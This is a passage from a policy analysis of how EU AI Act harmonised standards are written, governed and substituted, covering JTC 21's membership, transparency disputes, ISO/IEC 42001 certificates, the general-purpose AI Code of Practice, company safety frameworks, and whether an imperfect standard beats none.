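The European committee has one advantage over ISO because its members work under a common set of fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, acknowledge this but still see a dilemma. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle questions of fairness itself, but if it waits for everyone with an interest to agree, it may never finish. They warn that a bias standard could be too vague to help providers or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. The Commission seems to have recognised part of the problem. In a January 2025 draft of its revised request, it told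 CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection.

### Why committees stay general

The committee can avoid the dilemma by writing a standard that doesn't answer the question. Gornet (2025) finds in her Télécom Paris doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid making hard choices about values. As a result, she argues, AI standards tend to repeat the ethical principles they were supposed to turn into practical measures.

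Gornet also interviewed JTC 21 experts. The AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of these technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. She concluded that the "AI trustworthiness framework", which covers subjects from logging to accuracy, risked largely restating existing legal and ethical requirements.

Gornet finished the thesis before JTC 21 released any draft harmonised standards for public comment, but the 2026 risk management draft fits her account, since it requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk without giving any levels. The breadth of the task, as well as reluctance, could also explain the missing levels. A committee that has to cover hiring, policing and medicine in one text could not write a sensible limit even if all its members were willing to, and Gornet calls this breadth an obstacle to clear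 requirements. We cannot tell from the draft alone how much of its generality comes from caution and how much from breadth.

### Who writes the drafts

If a committee makes choices about values, its membership matters. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It argues that a few large technology firms dominate the work. But the committee's own inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

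The two figures may differ partly because they classify people differently. A self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in one and as an independent in the other. A questionnaire also misses members who do not answer it. The Commission could not settle the matter because it holds no official figures and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

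A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, which depends on how much time people can spend on the work. One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Gornet found a similar gap in JTC 21, where experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and campaigners often lack time and money. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, so a company can influence several votes this way.

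Interviewees described OpenAI and several other large AI developers as largely absent from the formal standards bodies, partly because their products work without a shared standard and they have little reason to learn the procedures. These companies prefer newer industry groups, which move faster. A standard for language models may therefore lack input from some of the companies that know the most about them.

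Outside interests do hold some important positions in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but those sums cover their work on all standards, not just AI.

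Opening the committee further can slow its work. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people who could not attend regularly had caused delays, because new participants reopened subjects on which the others had nearly agreed. JTC 21 was already late, so this was a serious drawback, and its shortened procedure of 2025 relied on a small group of experienced members.

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes highly specialised knowledge, much of it found in companies, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) agree that this knowledge is valuable but note that companies can also use their position to shape a standard to suit themselves.

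In the screening example, the Commission's argument is strong for one part of the work and weak for another. Engineers are the right people to establish that the software raises 38 false alarms for each extra patient it finds, and perhaps to reduce that number to 20. Their training gives them no special authority to decide whether 38 is too many. Patients, doctors and whoever pays for the follow-up tests have at least as good a claim to that decision. However, the technical work and the decision are hard to separate in a meeting, because a company can say that a limit it dislikes is technically impossible, and members without engineers of their own would find that difficult to check.

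### What outsiders can see

The public cannot easily find out who argued for what. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who pass on information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, the Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

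The group had already taken its complaint about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman on 16 July (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. Ombudswoman Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry in September and, in the same letter, asked to inspect Commission documents.

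According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the case concerns more than engineering because the standards bodies have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems so that they respect fundamental rights. The choice between settings A and B is one such choice.

The Commission's main legal defence is its narrow reading of the Court of Justice's ruling on access to standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on appeal in favour of disclosure.

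The Commission has had to disclose EN 18286, by its own reasoning, since the citation took effect in October 2026. A rejected job applicant can therefore ask it for the text, which the standards bodies normally sell, to find out what the maker of the hiring software should have done. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay closed because the Commission considers that they have no legal effect and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

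This is a defensible reading of a case about finished standards, but it gives the public access only after the committee has made the important choices. Outsiders can comment on a complete draft at the enquiry, but they can't see which options the committee rejected earlier or who opposed them. Publishing committee members' affiliations would do little commercial harm, since a list of employers contains none of the text that standards bodies sell.

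In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency, but the Ombudsman cannot force EU institutions to comply. By then the first standard was already in force, and JTC 21 had been writing the others for years under the old rules.

### How the Commission keeps control

The Commission can influence the work by sending observers to meetings and by deciding whether to cite a finished standard. CEN and CENELEC must also report to it every six months on their progress and on how they have involved smaller firms and civil society. Five members of the responsible AI Office unit can open the committee's files. If the standards fall short, the Act lets the Commission write its own common specifications.

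*European standardization in flux*, a 2026 article by Hennessy and Mügge in the *Journal of Standardisation*, examines how the EU uses such powers over CEN-CENELEC, ETSI, ISO and IEC. It draws on policy documents, public events, ten research interviews and other conversations in Brussels. Most people would speak openly only off the record, so readers cannot check some of the claims against a named source.

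Hennessy and Mügge place the EU's methods of steering standards bodies on a scale from hard legal control to soft influence. The EU has the most control over the European bodies, because their authority to write harmonised standards comes from EU law and the EU can withdraw it. International bodies such as ISO don't depend on the EU in this way, so the EU has to rely more on persuasion, funding or public support for their work. On AI, Hennessy and Mügge find that the Commission has intervened to an exceptional degree, with its officials taking an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

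The Commission says its officials explain the law and do not interfere with the technical content of the standards, but in practice explaining the law can affect that content. When the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, it was interpreting the law, and JTC 21 then had to write a different standard. This weakens the claim that private companies alone decide what the standards contain.

Hennessy and Mügge warn that such intervention may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly. Companies send experts to these committees because they expect to shape the result, and they may send fewer if officials effectively decide it. But the Commission, unlike private standards bodies, answers to an elected Parliament, which is a good reason to prefer more intervention to less on questions about rights.

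The Commission can also block a bad standard more easily than it can get a good one. If it refused to cite the risk management standard because the standard sets no limits, providers would approach the December 2027 deadline without a standard on that subject. The Commission could write common specifications instead, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. If it did write them, it would face the same choice as the committee and have to name a level of acceptable risk, which the legislators had declined to do.

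### Where the choice ends up

If neither the law nor the standard sets a limit, the provider does. The maker of the screening software chooses between A and B, records its reasons and puts the product on the market. It may choose carefully, but it also has a commercial interest in the choice, and the patients whom the software misses have no part in the sale. A hospital that pays for every follow-up test may prefer software with few false alarms, and "95.7% accurate" looks better in a brochure than "80.9% accurate".

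An inspector can question the choice later, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that authorities may lack the access and resources to reconstruct why a provider chose one measure over another. If the provider has followed a cited standard that covers the requirement, the inspector also has to overcome the presumption of conformity. A file that records the reasons for choosing setting B might satisfy every clause of the standard even if most doctors would have chosen A.

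Courts may make the final decision, at least on fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell argue that no technical standard can be used to certify that a product respects these rights, because whether someone has violated them depends on the circumstances and a judge must decide. They still think standards can encourage good practice. On their view, a provider of hiring software could follow every relevant standard and still lose a discrimination case. But first a rejected applicant would have to suspect the software, find evidence and sue, and by then it might have ranked thousands of other people.

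## What do companies and regulators use while a standard is missing?

By December 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard, for quality management. A company that wants to show that its AI system is accurate, robust or secure can instead devise its own method, pay for a certificate under an international standard, or follow the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could also write common specifications to stand in for a missing standard. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, and several have written their own safety frameworks.

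| Substitute | Author | Precision | Outside checking | Effect under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's own method | The provider | Whatever the provider chooses | Usually none before sale; an inspector may check later | None; the provider must show that it complies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | International committee | Detailed on procedures, no limits for the product | Private auditor | No presumption of conformity |
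| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Detailed on which systems the Act covers | None | Not binding |
| Common specifications | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Whatever the Commission chooses | Same as for a harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Detailed on procedures; developers set their own risk limits | AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases | Accepted way to show compliance, but no presumption |
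| Company safety framework | The developer | Varies | Whatever the developer invites or another law requires | None by itself |

### A provider's own assessment

Most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, need no outside approval before sale. The provider checks its quality system, documentation and design against the law, then signs a declaration that the product conforms. Without a standard, the provider also has to decide what the law's general terms require.

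In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried such an assessment on software that recognises emotions in faces. The software is part of an art installation that uses a webcam to change a film's plot according to the viewer's expression. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt its model. They assessed it with a catalogue, a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers six subjects, including fairness and data protection, but the researchers had time only for reliability and fairness.

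The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions and got 54% of them right, about twice what guessing would achieve. But it gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%, which means it rated the four emotions almost equally likely and picked whichever came out slightly ahead. The researchers found this by looking at the probabilities behind its answers, since the accuracy figure did not show it. They could not check fairness because the pictures had no labels for sex, race or age.

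They then built a larger network, added a third collection of pictures and used another program to label the faces. The new model got 68% right, and its confidence rose to 79%. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of pictures, so the true gain may be smaller or larger than 14 points. The rise in confidence is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. If 79% is the average over all the test pictures, the model is now overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time.

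The Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy did not help the researchers decide whether these results were good enough. They applied a minimum of 60% without giving a source for it, and the same model would have failed at 70%. They also accepted a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, without giving a criterion. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was 46%, at least 22 points below every other age group. The researchers recorded this as a known limitation, because older people were not the installation's main audience, and still passed the model on fairness.

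These may be sensible choices for an art installation. But a stricter assessor could have failed the model on the same data, and neither the Act nor the catalogue would have shown which assessor was right.

Answering the questionnaire led the researchers to find and fix faults. But they stress that completing it does not amount to compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and does not replace the Act's conformity assessment.

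A company selling this software would face another obstacle, which the paper does not discuss. Emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, so until the company can apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full, it must pay an outside body to assess the software, however good its own tests are. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps a similar condition for some products that other EU safety laws already cover. If one of those laws lets manufacturers assess themselves only when they have applied its harmonised standards, they must also have applied standards or common specifications for all the high-risk AI requirements. Otherwise, they too must pay for an outside assessment.

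### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

According to the think tank CEPA, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies do the audits, not ISO, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies since 2025. National accreditation services can check that an auditor is competent. In January 2026 the British service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first body it approved to issue this certificate.

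An auditor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. At the maker of the hiring software, the auditor would look for an assessment of the risk that the software rejects good applicants unfairly, a person responsible for that risk, and evidence that someone followed up on complaints. The auditor would not run the software on 10,000 test applicants or decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. A certificate covers only the activities it names. Large technology companies have certified parts of their AI operations, so a buyer needs to check whether the certificate covers the product.

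The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity because the Act grants one only for standards that the Commission has cited and for common specifications. Autischer and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation, not the individual AI system. But EN 18286 also concerns the organisation and does give a presumption, so this cannot be the whole reason. The difference is that JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to match Article 17 of the Act.

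A certificate is still useful in a sale because it lets a hospital or bank without AI specialists know that an outsider has examined how the supplier manages its risks. But it cannot guarantee accurate answers or freedom from bias, as CEPA's commentary acknowledges, so the commentary goes too far when it concludes that "the market is already deciding what counts as safe". CEPA expects companies to adopt both the international and the European standard. Large firms can afford this, but small ones may struggle to pay for two sets of consultants and auditors.

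### Commission guidelines

The European Commission has published guidelines on banned AI practices and on what counts as an AI system, according to its *AI Act* page. In May 2026 it added draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It had missed the February deadline for this draft, which is not legally binding, according to The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

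The draft is fairly precise about the Act's scope. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summary reports that a high-risk system stays in that category even if a person takes part in the decision. The maker of the hiring software therefore cannot avoid the category by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. Splitting the product into one program that reads CVs and another that ranks them would not avoid it either, because the Commission would assess the two as one system.

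The company learns from this that it has to meet the accuracy requirement, but not how accurate the software must be. The Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying the technical requirements themselves. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring software begin, for guidance on monitoring a system after sale, including a template for the monitoring plan.

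Guidelines are quicker to write than standards because the Commission does not need a committee's consensus. A company that follows them can expect the Commission to read the law the same way, but a court may read it differently. Under the Act, following guidelines also does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities, as following a cited standard does.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act gives the Commission a stronger tool by letting it write common specifications. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard (European Commission, *Article 41*, paragraph 3). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says instead that only harmonised standards do so.

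They are also harder to ignore than a standard. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution meets the legal requirements at least equally well.

The Commission can use this power only if two conditions hold. First, it must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or delivered something that does not match the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard on the same requirement, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference "within a reasonable period".

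According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies still missed it. The second condition is harder to judge, because the Act does not define a reasonable period. The risk management draft has been out for enquiry, so the Commission can plausibly say that it expects to cite that standard in time. That argument will weaken for any subject that still has no finished standard in late 2027.

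The Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged, and the Commission had said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use the article. Any common specifications would be temporary, because the Commission has to repeal them, or the parts that overlap, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement. A company might then have to change its procedures twice in a few years, which is a reason for the Commission not to write them when a standard is nearly finished.

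The Omnibus also lets some high-risk systems meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement without an AI standard. A system now qualifies if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions. This works only because the Cyber Resilience Act already covered much of what the AI Act requires on cybersecurity, whereas no comparable law sets how accurate hiring software must be.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

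The Commission has not asked for any standards on general-purpose models, so it cannot write common specifications for them. Developers of these models can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all of these developers. Its chapter on safety and security is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

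The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A developer writes a safety and security framework, then identifies and analyses the large-scale risks of its model, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It decides whether those risks are acceptable, takes precautions and protects the model from theft. It must also report to the AI Office before release and report serious incidents. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as a provider does under the European draft on risk management. But it has to explain its criteria to a regulator and, in many cases, let independent evaluators test the model.

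Some commitments needed explaining more than a year later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) set out how to interpret the eighth, on who in a company answers for these risks. Developers must allocate responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist, because it found that the rule on allocating responsibilities most needed clarification. A company could follow the whole checklist and still release a dangerous model, but someone there would have been responsible for raising objections.

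### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. A later list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has 21 names, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. These totals are weak evidence about safety, because most of the companies on the list do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter.

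Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. The first list of signatories also contained no Chinese companies. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. They do not get the presumption of conformity, so the AI Office has no presumption to rebut if it doubts a signatory's model. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which could have given the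 Code more weight. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

The Code does not cover products built on these models. If the hiring software uses a signatory's language model, the software's maker may receive better documentation of the model's limits, but it still has to show that the finished software ranks applicants accurately.

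### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to The Brussels Times, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

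The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

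Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent evaluations of models and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq gives a number only for the second group, which had 30 companies, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

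Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office judges even companies that rejected the Code against it. Meta could then use different methods, but it would have to explain how they satisfy the Code. The Act itself requires only that developers meet the duties it sets out.

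Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It is building secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let officials check a developer's claims by experiment, though they would face the same measurement problems as everyone else.

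### The frameworks that companies write themselves

Some developers had safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before any law required them. These documents usually name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and describe how the company will test for them. They also list the precautions the company will take if a model reaches a given level of capability. The company chooses the levels, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Outside evaluators such as METR see what the company agrees to show them.

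A framework of this kind has no legal force by itself. It gains some when the developer writes it to fulfil the Code of Practice, or when a state law such as California's requires the developer to follow its published framework.

A company can also write more precise rules for its own models than a committee can write for a whole industry. Its engineers know what the models can do and can revise the rules within weeks. But being able to revise the rules also lets the company weaken a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

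Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a central pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

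The argument for the change is reasonable. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the most advanced models may come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause may not make anyone safer. But the exception applies when competition is close, which is also when a company has most reason to release a model too early. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a lead is "significant".

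Anthropic made the change openly, so customers and critics could compare the two versions. It did not need a regulator's approval. A company that found a harmonised standard just as inconvenient would have to persuade the committee to revise it, or stop following it and give up the presumption of conformity.

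## Is an imperfect standard better than none?

Several writers favour publishing AI standards before the methods behind them are mature. Bisconti and Galisai explain why AI is hard to standardise, but still conclude that standards are the only credible way to turn the AI Act's duties into engineering work that outsiders can check. They admit that the result is "not a guarantee of perfect behaviour". O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, AI governance researchers concerned with very advanced AI, supported safety standards while NIST was still drafting its risk framework. They expected privately written standards to remain a main source of mandatory safety measures, and wanted safety researchers to help write them.

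An imperfect standard omits something important, such as a limit on errors, or relies on a test only loosely related to harm. Without a standard, the law still applies, but no agreed document explains how to comply with it.

### A floor for careless companies

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a safety standard sets a "floor", or minimum, against which anyone can judge a developer. It also makes that minimum easier to reach. Suppose the maker of the hiring software has never checked how it treats applicants with career gaps. Without a standard, someone at the company has to realise that this matters and design a test. With one, the company can read the requirement and hire someone who has run the same test elsewhere.

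In a comment under their post, someone who wrote an earlier report on AI standards says that standards mostly spread good practice from leading companies to the rest and rarely change what the leaders do. The post's argument is therefore stronger for firms that sell hiring software than for the few developers whose newest models might help someone build a biological weapon.

Careless companies can also ignore a minimum standard that nobody enforces. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, cites a database of almost 300 AI standards but finds it difficult to tell how widely companies use them. Companies can also drop voluntary practices. Meta described the training data for its first LLaMA model in the model card, a public summary of how a model works, but had not done so for Llama 2 when Gupta wrote. He concludes that practice will be consistent only if the law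 requires it.

But legal force can make false reassurance worse, because buyers trust an officially recognised standard more. A hospital manager who sees that screening software follows such a standard may stop asking how many ill patients the software misses. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar organisations from concluding that a system is safe just because they have completed a checklist. They also want standards bodies to state how much each standard reduces the worst risks, but nobody can yet work out how much most AI standards reduce risk. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers publish a list of what they have and have not tested, which a specialist would read but a busy manager might not.

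### An invented example

Whether false reassurance cancels out the benefit of a standard depends on how much it cuts the failure rate and how many more systems people use because they trust the standard. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose organisations have 1,000 deployments of an AI system, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure within a year. Without a standard, they can expect 20 failures. A weak standard cuts the rate to 1.5%, or 15 failures in 1,000 deployments, but more organisations buy the system because of it.

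| Deployments with the standard | Expected failures at 1.5% | Change from 20 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 15 | 5 fewer |
| 1,200 | 18 | 2 fewer |
| 1,333 | 19.995 | Almost none |
| 1,500 | 22.5 | 2.5 more |
| 2,000 | 30 | 10 more |

At a 1.5% failure rate, failures stay below 20 only up to 1,333 deployments (20 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 1,333.3). The total falls only if deployments grow by a smaller factor than the old failure rate divided by the new one. Here that ratio is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33, so deployments can grow by almost a third. A standard that cut the rate to 1% would let them almost double.

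Growth in deployments counts against the standard only if the standard caused it. If falling prices would have raised deployments to 1,500 anyway, there would have been 30 failures without the standard and 22.5 with it.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of using AI. Suppose the 500 extra deployments replace a manual procedure that fails 3% of the time. Without the standard, there would be 20 failures from AI and 15 from the manual procedure, or 35 in total. With it, there would be 22.5, all from AI. The standard would increase AI failures but reduce total failures. It would increase total failures only if the manual procedure failed less than 0.5% of the time.

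Severity could change the answer in the other direction. Suppose two of the original 20 failures are grave and the standard prevents only minor ones. At 1,333 deployments the total is still about 20, but the expected number of grave failures rises from 2 to 2.7. Also, if every provider follows the same faulty method, many products can fail in the same way at once. O'Keefe and colleagues list favoring uniformity over experimentation as one of the drawbacks of standards.

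Nobody can put real numbers into this calculation yet, because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that when the right threshold is unknown, a standard could require staged release, in which a provider adds users gradually and watches for early signs of trouble. The provider might then find a problem at 1,100 deployments instead of 2,000.

### Evidence that outsiders can compare

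Bisconti and Galisai argue that without a standard, each provider has to invent its own way to prove that its system is adequate, and each assessor has to make sense of an unfamiliar file. They want a standard to specify the file's structure, including an index, a table linking each piece of evidence to a legal duty, and a log of later changes. Providers would report test results with margins of error and supply a test environment in which outsiders could rerun the tests.

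A standard can help even when its test is mediocre. Suppose a standard sets one way to measure the gap between the rates at which hiring software rejects men and women, and one product's gap rises from 3 to 9 percentage points after an update. An inspector now has a good reason to ask what changed, even though the test may not capture everything people mean by fairness.

A standard can also make products comparable without setting a level that counts as good enough. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives the example of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from a professional body for engineers. It defines five measurable levels for each audience, such as users or auditors, but does not link them to risk. A buyer can use it to see that one product reaches a higher level than another, but not to find out which level a hospital needs.

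Once a score has legal or commercial value, however, companies have a reason to improve the score instead of the product. If a standard required the bias benchmark BBQ, for example, companies could raise their scores by switching to models that reason better, and a rejected applicant would learn little from the scores, even though they would be easy to compare. Process standards have a similar problem when engineers complete files instead of looking for faults.

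Bisconti and Galisai propose having testers independent of the development team attack the system, and regularly updating the collection of attacks. Updating the attacks makes the test harder to prepare for, but also makes results from different years harder to compare. A standard could keep some tests fixed to show trends and change others to catch companies that had prepared only for the fixed ones. That would cost more, and it would not help if both sets measured the wrong thing.

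### Something to hold a company to

An inspector who thinks a system's accuracy is not "appropriate" has to defend an interpretation of that word. It is easier to prove that a company failed to keep a log required by a standard. But Pouget and Zuhdi warn that immature standards could make enforcement inconsistent. One country's inspector might accept the hiring software while another rejects the same version.

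A clear duty also gives the company a defence, which is easier to establish when the standard is weak. Suppose the screening software misses a patient's cancer at the setting that raises fewer false alarms. If a cited accuracy standard allowed that setting because the provider had recorded its reasons, the patient would find it harder to show that the provider broke the law.

Following a standard could also help a provider defend itself under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm from defective products. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026). Under the directive, a court will presume a product defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, according to the European Parliament's summary. A provider that had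 followed a cited standard would probably use the presumption of conformity to argue that its product met those rules.

The patient could then lose the presumption of a defect but could still prove the defect in other ways. The 2022 proposal for the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, lists safety requirements as one of several factors a court would consider, along with foreseeable use and misuse. A weak standard would therefore make the claim harder to prove without blocking it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that breaking the safety rules for high-risk AI bears directly on whether a court considers a product defective. A company that ignored the standard and could not show that it had complied in another way would be in a worse position than one that followed it.

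### Less guesswork for small firms

Vague rules cost small firms more per customer than large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a legal opinion on the AI Act costs €50,000. A company with 20 customers pays €2,500 per customer, while one with 5,000 pays €10. Pouget and Zuhdi say this happened under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, where unclear duties and the cost of working them out disproportionately harmed small and medium-sized companies.

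A standard can replace some of that legal advice, but it has its own fixed costs. If following it costs €20,000, the small company's cost per customer falls to €1,000. If it costs €80,000 because the company needs consultants and auditors, the cost per customer rises to €4,000, compared with €16 for the large company. Large companies can also use their stronger presence on the committee to argue for requirements they already meet. O'Keefe and colleagues count such industry influence among the main risks of standard setting.

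They suggest free access to the text and how-to guides, since standards often cost hundreds of dollars each. Free access would help, but buying the document is usually a small part of the expense, and the scale of the duties matters more. Because the draft of EN 18286 left the rule on proportionate duties out of its legal mapping, a small firm could either follow the full standard at high cost or scale it down and risk losing the presumption of conformity.

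Regulators can also manage without an AI standard if they know the product well. Pouget and Zuhdi report that between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. No standard covered their use of AI, though general medical device standards still applied. Most of the devices did one narrow task and had learned from well-defined data, so regulators felt able to judge them. The same approach would be less reliable for a chatbot that can answer any medical question.

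### Auditors learn by auditing

O'Keefe and colleagues expect standards to give private auditors something to audit against. Gupta adds that an established auditing trade can help a government enforce a later law. Even a process standard gives auditors practice in tracing a complaint through a company's records and checking whether anyone acted on it. They would still need those skills if the committee later added numerical limits.

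But checking records does not teach auditors to judge whether a bias test measures bias. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that if precise standards prove too hard to write, the system will depend more on regulators and auditors who can question a product for themselves. An imperfect standard therefore requires auditors to have more expertise but gives them less chance to develop it. Auditors who have built a business on checking documents may also resist a revision that requires laboratories.

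Governments can reduce these problems by testing auditors' technical knowledge as well as their familiarity with the standard. Gupta suggests a government-run accreditation scheme for AI auditors. Bisconti and Galisai want authorities for medicine or transport to train alongside those for digital technology, because otherwise each may assume the other is checking a particular safeguard.

### A first edition that can be revised

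A published standard gives its users something to criticise. Auditors can report clauses that every company passes, and companies can report tests that give unstable results, so that the committee can correct the text. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that standards bodies face less legal and bureaucratic work than legislators, so they can usually change a standard faster than a government can change a law.

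Standards may still be updated too slowly for AI. Pouget and Zuhdi write that standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update. In October 2026, a chatbot standard last revised five years earlier would predate the release of ChatGPT. By the time a standard is revised, companies will have built software around the old tests and consultants will have sold courses on them, so a successful first edition is more expensive to change.

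The risk is smaller for requirements that go out of date slowly, such as a duty to investigate complaints, than for a named benchmark that may be too easy for the next model. A committee can reduce this risk by listing such benchmarks in a technical report instead of the standard. Pouget and Zuhdi describe technical reports as quicker to produce.

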